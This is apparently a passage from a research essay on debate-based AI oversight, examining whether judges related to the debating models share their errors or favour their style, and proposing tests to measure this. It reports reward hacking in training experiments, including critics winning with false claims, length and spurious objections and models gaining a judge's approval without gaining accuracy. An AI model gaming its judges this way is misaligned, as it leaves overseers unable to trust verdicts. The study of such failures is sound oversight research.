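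Without a prior, this judge would be right 73.1% of the time on every question. The prior raises its overall accuracy by eight percentage points but roughly halves its accuracy on questions where the judge starts out wrong.

In this example, debate raises the judge's accuracy by only 1.5 points over the 80% it would get by answering alone. Debate corrects 37.8% of the judge's mistakes but also leads it to abandon 7.6% of its correct answers, and the judge starts with four times as many correct answers as mistakes. If the debate added only 0.5 in log-odds for the correct answer, accuracy would be 75.8%, which is worse than with no debate.

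*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models share errors. Ten open-weight judges compared pairs of responses, and their mistakes overlapped so much that their votes provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Under the usual formula, $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges, so 3.51 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2.

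The experimenters predicted that judges from the same model family would share more errors than unrelated judges. Family did not generally explain the overlap, although on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.19 higher within families than between them. Even on that dataset, the ten judges were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

These were errors in comparing responses, so they may not match the errors models make when answering questions. If they did match, the judge in the example would share 36% of the debaters' errors at a correlation of 0.2 and be 72.7% accurate on the questions the debaters' model gets wrong. At a correlation of 0.39, it would share 51% of the errors and be 64.4% accurate on those questions. An unrelated judge would do better than a related one, but worse than a judge whose errors were independent.

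### When the judge is the debaters' own model

The judge is most likely to share the debaters' errors when it is another copy of the same model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this case in their 2024 experiments. On the five text-only tasks without hidden information, Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate judging debates between its own copies than answering the questions directly. Khan and colleagues had found a similar result with GPT-4.

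This is what the worked example predicts if debate does little to favour the correct answer, but there are other explanations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that here the judge was no weaker than the debaters, so it had little to learn from them. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

Two of their weaker judges, Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5, allow a rough comparison between related and unrelated models. They were about equally good at judging, but only Gemini Pro 1.0 was related to the debaters. On the same tasks, GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate with debate than without it (p = 0.037), while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Errors shared by Gemini Pro 1.0 and the debaters could produce this pattern, but a significant result for one judge and not the other doesn't show that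 the two judges differed.

The experimenters also separated the questions that the debaters' model got right from those it got wrong. They did this through open debate, where one debater, the protagonist, chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. They reused the existing debates and treated the copy defending the model's own direct answer as the protagonist. That answer was correct on 84% of questions in the tasks without hidden information and on 88% in those with a hidden text.

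Judges were less accurate when the protagonist was wrong. Errors the judge shares with the debaters may partly explain this, but questions the debaters' model gets wrong are probably also harder for any judge.

In open consultancy, a single model argues for the answer it prefers, and judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much more accurate when the model's preferred answer was wrong, and somewhat less accurate when it was right. Debate therefore weakened the effect of the model's error on the verdict, even though the opponent was a copy of the same model.

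Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or made them less accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments from the debaters. This would give the judge's initial opinion more weight.

Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in proposer-critic debates about 976 programming problems. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3.5-122B, and the original judge was the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. The researchers then had Qwen3.5-122B judge the same transcripts, so the judge and debaters were the same model. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which equally weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions and has a maximum of 1.

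| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

With the larger judge, the advantage of full debate over hearing only the proposer's defence fell from 0.140 to 0.033, because this judge did much better without a critic. The remaining advantage was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.058). A critic can therefore help a judge that is a copy of it, which suggests copies don't share every error. Randomness in generating text can lead two copies to reason differently about the same problem, and one may notice a flaw the other missed.

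This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors, because the new judge was both more capable and more closely related to the debaters. It scored hardly any higher in debate than the old judge. More shared errors could have cancelled out the benefit of its greater ability, but a simpler explanation is that the critic's ability may have limited how well either judge could do. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate clearly helped, judges that saw the critic scored within 0.03 of the critic's own score.

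### A critic with the same blind spot

In proposer-critic debate, a shared error can prevent disagreement. If the critic is free to agree and has the same misconception as the proposer, the judge sees a wrong solution with no objection to it.

Suppose the judge's log-odds for accepting a wrong solution are −1 when the critic objects and 1 when the critic agrees. If the critic misses 20% of wrong solutions, the judge accepts 36.1% of them. If the critic is a copy of the proposer and misses 60%, the judge accepts 54.6%. This increase doesn't require the judge to share the copies' error.

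Elasky and Nakasako found a similar problem in earlier experiments on coding and reasoning, where both debaters chose their own positions. Judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, and the debate transcripts strengthened this tendency. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as either method.

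In the later experiments with a critic, verdicts depended heavily on whether the critic was right. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of the relevant cases that a judge identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564.

This drop has at least three possible explanations. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where judges also struggle. Judges may simply repeat the critic's opinion. Or the judge may have the same blind spots as the critic, since all the pairings came from a single developer. Separating these explanations would require judges from other model families.

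There is some evidence that judges repeat the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether judges had checked the solution themselves. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A judge that stops checking can adopt an error it would not have made on its own.

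Better critics helped judges overcome their initial leanings. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many wrong solutions. The critic's opening lowered the share of wrong solutions accepted by 35.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B and 20.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct solutions without a critic. The critic's opening raised the share of correct solutions it accepted by 33.3 points, but also raised the share of wrong ones by 8.5 points. In these cases, a related critic corrected the judge's errors more often than it reinforced them.

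### Judges that start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether self-play debate can correct a judge's belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The study used ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, with ten narrower questions on each.

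The researchers gave model judges a general belief about the topic in their instructions. For example, a judge might start with the false belief that supersonic aircraft had never existed. It would then decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for them or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. In a separate condition, the judges received no added belief.

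The table shows accuracy before and after debate for three of the judges.

| Judge | No added belief | False belief added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Two other judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, became more accurate after debate when they started with a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most but was still wrong on about 80% of questions.

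The results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 are worse than the worked example predicts. In that example, debate adds the same amount in favour of the correct answer whatever the judge believes, so it should always make a mistaken judge more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 moved from −1.9 to −2.4 in log-odds when its belief was false, and from 2.4 to 2.7 when its belief was true, so debate seems to have strengthened the belief in both cases. This could happen if the judge looked for flaws mainly in the arguments it disagreed with. A shared error would then do more damage than the 37.8% figure suggests.

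This result calls for caution because a false statement in a judge's instructions may affect the judge differently from a false belief learned in training. The judge may treat the statement as a role to play. Also, Claude Sonnet 4's changes nearly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy with an added belief didn't change significantly.

The experiment wasn't designed to compare related and unrelated judges. Claude Sonnet 4, which has the same developer as the debaters, had the largest drop among the five proprietary judges when none had an added belief, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). But GPT-5.2, which has a different developer, became even less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 when it started with a false belief, so a judge doesn't have to be related to the debaters for this effect to occur. The study also didn't establish which statements Claude Opus 4.5 believed,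 so it can't show how often the judges shared its errors.

Human judges did better, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). About half of them started from a false general belief. People who were less confident beforehand tended to improve more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell for all three small open models that judged without an added belief, with the largest drop for Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

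In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used copies of one model as both debaters and the judge. They chose questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three smaller open models, all now several generations old. The models were often neutral when answering directly but usually declared fewer ties when judging debates, although this varied between tasks.

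When the researchers then used different debaters with the same judge, the share of ties hardly changed. It depended mainly on the judge, and they concluded that judges keep their initial stance regardless of which models debate.

The share of debates a judge calls a tie is weak evidence that it keeps taking the same side when the debaters change. A judge that declares ties in 20% of debates could pick "yes" in the rest with one set of debaters and "no" with another, and its share of ties would still be 20%. The experiment does show that judges differ in how readily they take sides.

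Another of their tests gives some reason to doubt that judges start with firm opinions. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of full arguments, it gave both very low scores and became extremely neutral. If it had strongly favoured one answer from the start, it might have scored that answer higher. But the instructions asked it to consider qualities such as depth and helpfulness, which a one-word answer can hardly have, so any opinion it had may not have shown.

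### The case for a related judge

A related judge may also understand the debaters' arguments better. Models from the same family probably share ways of setting out a proof or explaining code, so a related judge might follow a difficult argument that an unrelated one would misread. Mahbub and Feng provide some support for this. They found that larger judges more readily accepted a rival's correct answer when the reasoning was in the judges' own words.

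The worked example shows how large this benefit would have to be. In one case, an unrelated judge's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of the debaters' model, and a related judge's errors have a correlation of 0.39. For the related judge to be as accurate as the unrelated judge on questions the debaters' model gets wrong, debate would have to add about 1.5 in log-odds for the correct answer instead of 1. The related judge's overall accuracy would then be about 87%, compared with 81.5% for the unrelated judge. If the related judge shared all the debaters' errors and the unrelated judge's errors were independent of them, debate would have to add about 3 instead of 1.

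A related judge could be the better choice if it understands the arguments much better than an unrelated judge and shares only some of the debaters' errors. But better understanding would make the arguments for both answers more effective, so it would help the correct side only on questions where that side has the stronger argument. A debater defending a popular misconception may have many convincing arguments for a judge that already believes it.

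## Does training by self-play enlarge the effect?

The debaters considered so far were already trained, so the judge's preference could affect only how it ruled on their arguments. During self-play training, the verdicts serve as rewards, and the debaters learn to write in ways that earn more of them. A preference that decides only a few verdicts before training could therefore come to influence every argument the debaters write.

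### What the rewards reinforce

Reinforcement learning usually compares several texts that a model wrote for the same prompt. It makes the model more likely to write those that earned an above-average reward and less likely to write the others. In self-play debate with shared weights, one copy earns $r$, the share of the judge's votes it wins, and the other earns $1-r$. Training then updates the same model on both copies' texts.

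An authorship bonus teaches this model nothing. Both copies receive it, so $r$ stays the same. It would teach nothing even without an opponent, because the same model wrote every text in the comparison. (The bonus can still make a judge accept more wrong solutions, but it gives the model no reason to write differently.)

The judge's prior has little influence on training when the experimenter assigns the answers, because it helps or hurts all texts defending the same answer equally. But in proposer-critic debate, the model chooses which answer to propose. If the judge believes a wrong answer, solutions that reach that answer will tend to earn more reward, and training could teach the proposer to make the judge's mistakes. This follows from how the rewards work, but no debate experiment seems to have measured how often it happens.

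Familiarity and style vary even between texts by the same author. Training reinforces any feature that raises a text's score, whichever copy wrote the text, and both copies learn it because they share weights.

The training method that Arnesen and colleagues used shows this happening in a single update. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side. Each speech's reward, $R$, was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training then pushed the model to prefer the first speech with probability

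$$\sigma\big(7(R_1-R_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. If the judge's confidence is 60% after one speech and 55% after the other, the target is 58.7%. Those five points might come from a better quotation or from phrasing that the judge finds familiar, and the update is the same either way.

### A two-by-two game

Suppose each debater can write plainly or in a style the judge favours. The favoured style beats plain writing 60% of the time, and two debaters who write the same way each win half their debates. The table shows one debater's win rate.

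| | Opponent writes plainly | Opponent uses the style |
|---|---|---|
| Debater writes plainly | 50% | 40% |
| Debater uses the style | 60% | 50% |

Using the style adds ten points whatever the opponent does, so both copies adopt it. Each still wins half its debates, as it did before training.

The incentive doesn't weaken as the style spreads, and even a small one is enough. If the style beat plain writing only 51% of the time, both copies would still adopt it, though more slowly. It would take ten times as long in a simple model where the log-odds of using the style rise in proportion to the extra reward. So with enough training, a bias too small for an experimenter to notice in a test could determine how the model always writes.

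This needn't make the judge less accurate. Suppose the correct side has an advantage of 1 in log-odds when both copies write plainly, which makes the judge right 73.1% of the time. The next table gives four versions of the style. Each version beats plain writing 58% to 60% of the time, averaged over both sides, and either side does better by using it.

| What the style does | Bonus for the correct side | Bonus for the wrong side | Judge accuracy once both use it |
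|---|---|---|---|
| Helps both sides equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.1% |
| Helps both equally, but displaces evidence worth 0.5 to the correct side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 62.2% |
| Helps the wrong side more | 0.2 | 0.7 | 62.2% |
| Helps the correct side more | 0.7 | 0.2 | 81.8% |

In the first row, training may even help slightly. If each copy used the style at random in half its debates before training, often only one of them would use it, and the judge would be right 72.6% of the time. Once both always use it, that source of error disappears. The bias then does harm only if the style displaces evidence or helps the wrong side more.

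The win rate is 50% in every row, so it doesn't show which case applies. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a steady win rate could likewise hide changes in both players, so they had each player face slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to improve for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for roughly the first 40%. But the same judge scored these debates, so a player that had only become better suited to that judge would also have appeared to improve.

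### Can the opponent expose empty writing?

One objection is that when a debater offers style without substance, its opponent can point out that the argument contains no evidence. If the judge takes this into account, the style may win less than half the time against plain writing, and both copies would then learn to avoid it.

This reply is strongest when style displaces evidence, because the opponent can point to the missing evidence. It is weaker when an argument has both good evidence and a style the judge likes. The opponent could object to the style, but it has no error to expose. It also shares the writer's habits, so it may not notice anything unusual about the style.

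Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals affected their judge. They compared debate with a format in which the judge read speeches for both answers, but neither side had seen the other's. Judge accuracy was 77% with debate and 75% without the exchange. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. But the debaters were small 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at refuting each other.

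Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent could still help during training without refuting anything. An unsupported claim may look weaker to the judge beside a well-supported one, which would reduce the reward for making it.

### Training for assigned answers

None of the experiments that trained or optimised debaters separated self-preference from other judge biases. So they can show whether making debaters more persuasive to a particular judge harms its verdicts, but not how much of any harm comes from the judge favouring text that resembles its own.

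A result from Khan and colleagues counts against the worry. They didn't train their debaters, but choosing the most persuasive of several drafts has a similar effect on a smaller scale. GPT-4-Turbo normally chose the drafts and also judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, chose the drafts instead, GPT-4-Turbo judged less accurately, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The judge was therefore more accurate when the arguments were chosen to match its own preferences than when they were chosen to match another model's.

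One explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were mostly good, so they helped the correct side more. Another is that GPT-4-Base was bad at choosing, since its strong position bias could have led it to pick weaker drafts. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, so this did not compare a related model with an unrelated one.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that GPT-4-Turbo chose drafts at least partly for qualities that other judges also favor. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, they too became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. Having an opponent also seems to have mattered, because in consultancy, which has none, the judge became less accurate as selection made the consultants more persuasive.

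Arnesen and colleagues raised judge accuracy by four points by training Llama debaters, with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The debaters may still have picked up some of the GPT-4 family's style, because before the self-play stage the researchers had trained them on transcripts of earlier debates, some between people and some between copies of GPT-4.

Training made the debaters much more persuasive. The final version won 67% of its debates against versions from other stages of training, compared with 31% for the version that had only learned from transcripts. Its speeches also contained 96% more words quoted from the story, which is the opposite of the harmful case, where style replaces evidence.

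By contrast, models trained as consultants, with no opponent, became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. They also seemed to quote less, although that change was barely significant. Of what the final version quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

The researchers also used an untrained GPT-4o to judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned something more general than how to win with one judge. But both judges came from OpenAI, so the debaters could have learned a style that OpenAI's models share.

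A result from the consultancy experiment suggests that familiarity could have played a part. The judge initially sided with the Llama consultant only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the judge had been trained on transcripts with human or GPT-4-Turbo consultants. It may have sided against the Llama consultant because Llama's speeches were worse than those in the transcripts or because they were unfamiliar. By the end of the consultant's training, the judge sided with it about half the time. If unfamiliar writing was the problem, part of what the consultant learned was to write more like the transcripts the judge was trained on.

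### Training a proposer and a critic

In proposer-critic debate, a habit can help in one role but not the other. To see what the critic added to their training on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues also trained a proposer alone, with the same smaller Gemini model as judge. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not in training.

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This is reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without doing the task better. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the 72.6% peak.

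The judge was related to the proposer in both set-ups, so the experiment shows that a critic can help even when all the models belong to one family, but not how much that relationship harms the judging. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained model had similar architectures and training data, but they discuss this as a way the experiment differs from people overseeing superhuman AI, not as a source of self-preference.

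In one of their less successful experiments, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one the judge preferred, without any criticism or debate. Any bonus the judge gave for authorship would have cancelled exactly, yet the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Equal authorship was not enough to prevent exploitation, because the judge was choosing partly on grounds other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues don't say how much of that was style.

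The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. This probably happened because good and bad solutions earn almost the same reward when the critic nearly always wins, so the proposer has little to learn from. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but they may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors.

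Training clearly enlarged a judge's bias here, but the bias was towards length. Judges from several model families share it, including those in Khan and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't evidence of self-preference. The unequal roles probably made the bias worse. Kenton and colleagues say the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its criticism to a solution it has already read, whereas the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any criticism.

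Even with the word limit, the critic relied partly on emphatic language and minor objections. Its instructions made little difference in the long run. When told to confirm correct solutions, it often did so at first but rarely conceded by late in training. It ended up behaving the same way when told to make the strongest case against the solution. Training might also undo an experimenter's attempt to keep both copies' styles equal through prompts.

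A further experiment supports the idea that an opponent can expose empty writing. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to make false claims, which easily swayed the judge. When the proposer could answer the criticism, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable throughout training, and the proposer's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge. The proposer's answers also became more aggressive. With the stronger judge, allowing a reply made no difference.

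Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the starting point may explain why their own results differed. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

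A proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse, because its training depends on comparisons between solutions. If spurious objections lower the reward for every solution by a similar amount, the better solutions still earn more. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so they accept a critic that lies as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. The judge's declining reliability would matter a great deal to someone who wants to use the verdicts.

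Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same questions in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. They then simulated increasing amounts of training by choosing solutions the judge scored higher and criticisms that lowered those scores. The 28 problems in the main analysis covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

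The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and the judges were Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, all from different developers than the debaters. On the programming problems, choosing solutions that the Qwen judge favored raised Claude's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Selection can therefore exploit a judge's mistakes even when the judge is unrelated to the debaters.

Adding a critic removed this effect on the programming problems, even though the researchers hadn't selected the criticisms for persuasiveness. Selecting the most persuasive criticisms made no clear further difference to accuracy. These results fit poorly with Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. But selection is a weaker form of optimisation than training, and a critic may only need to improve once the proposer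 has learned to get past it.

Some of Arcadia's transcripts show the judge responding to substance. The judge gave one wrong program a 59% chance of being correct when the criticism failed to find a case where the program broke, and no chance when the criticism worked out such a case. But on another problem, even the best criticisms failed to find one, and selecting criticisms for persuasiveness lowered accuracy.

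### Training against a model's own verdicts

The closest test of a judge that is another copy of the trained model did not involve debate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 4B model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers. Training then made it more likely to give the answers it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, but no opponent criticised the answers.

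Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length before it answered, so that it would make more mistakes. After two rounds of training, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate hardly changed, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the rise.

Shared errors don't fully explain why the judge accepted wrong answers. When it solved the problems itself, without seeing the model's answers, it was right 93% of the time. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. The bias toward longer text that helped Kenton and colleagues' critic doesn't explain the result either, because the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average.

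Zhou also had other models judge the answers, which gives a rough comparison between related and unrelated judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted wrong answers in one training run and the change in log-odds calculated from those figures.

| Judge | Before training | After training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the trained model's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1.64 |
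| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |

The model's own judge changed the most, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to that judge. An authorship bonus can't explain the increase, because the same model wrote the answers before and after training. The model could have moved towards wording more familiar to the judge or found some other weakness in the judge.

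The other results in the table don't divide neatly by family. The acceptance rates of the three Qwen judges rose by 20 to 26 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. But Gemma already accepted most wrong answers, which left less room for an increase. In log-odds, its rate rose about as much as Qwen3 8B's and more than Qwen3 14B's. The judges also differed in ability, so these results can't isolate the effect of being related.

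Choosing judges from other families didn't solve the problem. After Zhou trained the Qwen model against a Llama judge, the judge's acceptance rate was still 40 percentage points above the model's accuracy. Much of this gap probably existed before training, since Llama accepted nearly half the wrong answers from the start. Zhou then rewarded only answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted by all three rose from 41% to 73%, and the model became no more accurate.

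## How can the effect be measured and reduced in self-play debate?

Khan and colleagues dismissed self-preference as a concern in self-play, whereas Elasky and colleagues list it among the biases that matter when models judge debate transcripts. Neither group measured it in self-play. Researchers could do so by having several judges read the same self-play debates and checking whether judges related to the debaters make different mistakes from unrelated judges.

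### A test with fixed transcripts

The experimenter first generates debates between two copies of one model, on questions with known answers. The judges are another copy of that model, a sibling (a model from the same developer or built on the same base model) and at least two unrelated models. They all read the same arguments, so any systematic difference between their verdicts comes from the judges. The unrelated judges should be about as accurate as the sibling when they answer the questions without a debate.

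Each debater should submit its first draft, since letting a model pick the best of several would fit the arguments to that model's preferences. The arguments also shouldn't mention names or positions such as "Debater A". Khan and colleagues wrote their prompts this way so that they could swap the debaters' order in a finished transcript.

Having each judge read both orders also helps screen out unsuitable judges. The Gemma judge in *Who Judges Matters* changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would do so on half of them, so Gemma was often choosing by position, which hides any other preference.

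Next, the experimenter asks the debaters' model each question directly, several times, and sorts the questions by whether its usual answer is right. Let $a_R$ be a judge's accuracy on the questions that model gets right, and $a_W$ its accuracy on those the model gets wrong. The estimated effect of being related to the debaters is

$$E = (a_R-a_W)_{\text{related}} - (a_R-a_W)_{\text{unrelated}}.$$

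Subtracting the unrelated judge's drop in accuracy corrects for the extra difficulty of the questions that the debaters' model gets wrong, as long as that difficulty affects both judges equally.

In the earlier worked example, a sibling judge that shares 51% of the debaters' errors is 85.7% accurate on questions the debaters' model gets right and 64.4% accurate on the others. An unrelated judge that shares 36% is 83.7% accurate on the first group and 72.7% on the second. $E$ is therefore about 10 points for the sibling, and it would be about 44 points for a copy of the debaters' model that shares all its errors.

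The meaning of $E$ also depends on the type of question. If only the debaters can read the source text, the judge has little basis for an opinion before the debate, so $E$ should mostly reflect wording. If the question relies on general knowledge, $E$ can also reflect shared beliefs. Running the test on both types of question would help separate the effects of wording and shared beliefs.

### How many questions the test needs

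Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a gap of $g$ in accuracy between two judges who disagree on a share $d$ of the questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{g^2}.$$

For a gap of 5 points and disagreement on 20% of questions, this gives about 630 questions. Only one judge would be right on 12.5% of them, and only the other on 7.5%. Questions on which the judges agree don't affect the gap, so it is efficient to have both judge the same debates.

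This figure is for a single comparison, such as accuracy on questions the debaters' model gets wrong. If that model is right 80% of the time, finding 630 errors takes about 3,150 questions, but the experimenter can find them from the model's direct answers, without running debates.

Estimating $E$ takes more data because $E$ combines two gaps, each with its own random error. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting an $E$ of 5 points takes about 1,250 questions of each kind. Detecting an $E$ of 10 points, as in the example, takes about 310 of each kind, or roughly 630 in total.

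These numbers apply only if the questions are independent. Khan and colleagues used up to five questions about the same story, and a judge misled about one might also be misled about another. An experimenter with such data should treat the story as the unit of analysis, and will usually need to collect more questions.

### Telling the causes apart

The value of $E$ doesn't show why related judges make different mistakes. Four further measurements would help.

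**The judge's prior.** Each judge answers the question before reading the debate, once with the two answers in each order, to show which answer it favours and how strongly. A model judge's probabilities may be unreliable. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes remained over 98% confident even when swapping the answers reversed its verdict.

The judge model's **familiarity** with each side's arguments can be measured as the average log-probability it assigns to their words. *Who Judges Matters* did this with one extra pass through the model per response. This method works only with models whose log-probabilities are available, mostly open-weight ones.

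A link between familiarity and winning wouldn't prove that judges reward familiarity, since better arguments may also be more predictable. Comparing two judges, $J$ and $K$, on the same transcript gets around this problem if both find the arguments equally strong. Let $L$ be a judge's log-odds for the correct answer, averaged over both orders. Let $\Pi$ be the correct answer's lead in the judge's prior, $F$ its lead in familiarity and $w$ the weight the judge gives to familiarity. In the earlier model of the verdict, argument strength then drops out:

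$$L_J-L_K = (\Pi_J-\Pi_K) + (w_JF_J-w_KF_K).$$

The experimenter can measure everything here except the two weights, and can estimate those from many debates. The estimates would be wrong if one judge understood the arguments better than another.

In a neutral rewrite, a model unrelated to any of the judges rewrites both sides' arguments in the same plain style, and the judges read the debates again. The model should leave quotations unchanged, because in a set-up like Khan and colleagues', an altered quotation would no longer match the story and the judge would distrust it. If judges unrelated to the debaters also become less accurate, the rewrite has probably removed evidence as well as style.

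One way to measure the effect is to give the judge false authorship labels. The experimenter tells the judge that its own model wrote the correct side and another model wrote the wrong side, then reverses the labels. Half the resulting change in log-odds is the bonus a side gets for being labelled as the judge's own. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, asking Claude Opus 4.6 to review a verdict described as either its own or another model's. In each of seven tests, its accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two descriptions. But the model saw only which answer the earlier verdict had chosen, so a label on a whole argument might have more effect.

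The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $E$ is positive and stays about the same after rewriting | The judge shares the debaters' beliefs |
| $E$ is positive but mostly disappears after rewriting | The model writes in a way the judge favours when it defends its own belief |
| $E$ is negative but mostly disappears after rewriting | The model writes in a way the judge favours when it defends the answer it doesn't believe |
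| $E$ is near zero, but related judges are less accurate on both kinds of question until the arguments are rewritten | Differences in wording add random errors without consistently favouring either answer |
| False labels change verdicts, but related and unrelated judges otherwise perform alike | The judge reacts to what it is told about authorship |
| None of these comparisons shows a difference | Being related has little effect, or one too small for the test to detect |

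Even the last result wouldn't show that the judges are unbiased, because they could all share the preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found. Human judges could help reveal this, but they are much more expensive. Khan and colleagues paid theirs $35 an hour.

With four judges, two orders and four versions of each transcript (the original, the rewrite and the two labelled versions), 630 debates require about 20,000 verdicts, roughly twice as many as *Who Judges Matters* collected.

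### When judges differ in ability

The hardest part of this test is finding judges of equal ability. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open models judge whether answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-7B had to give a verdict in at most ten tokens, it was 95.9% accurate on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning. Two judges that match on one subject may therefore differ a lot on another. Matching them on direct answers isn't enough either, because following a debate is a different skill.

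The nearest existing data come from Khan and colleagues, who had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo (OpenAI), Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) and Mixtral (Mistral) judge the same debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo on 400 questions about stories. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was 75.6% accurate, compared with 92.5% when it could read the story. More capable judges were generally more accurate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo caught up with Claude 2.1 only after the researchers fine-tuned it on debates between people.

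The judge most closely related to the debaters was therefore also the most capable, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the effect of relatedness. GPT-4-Turbo had also chosen the debaters' arguments from 16 drafts, so they suited its preferences. Its accuracy when given the story suggests that the debaters' model would get only about 30 of the 400 questions wrong, too few for a useful estimate of $E$.

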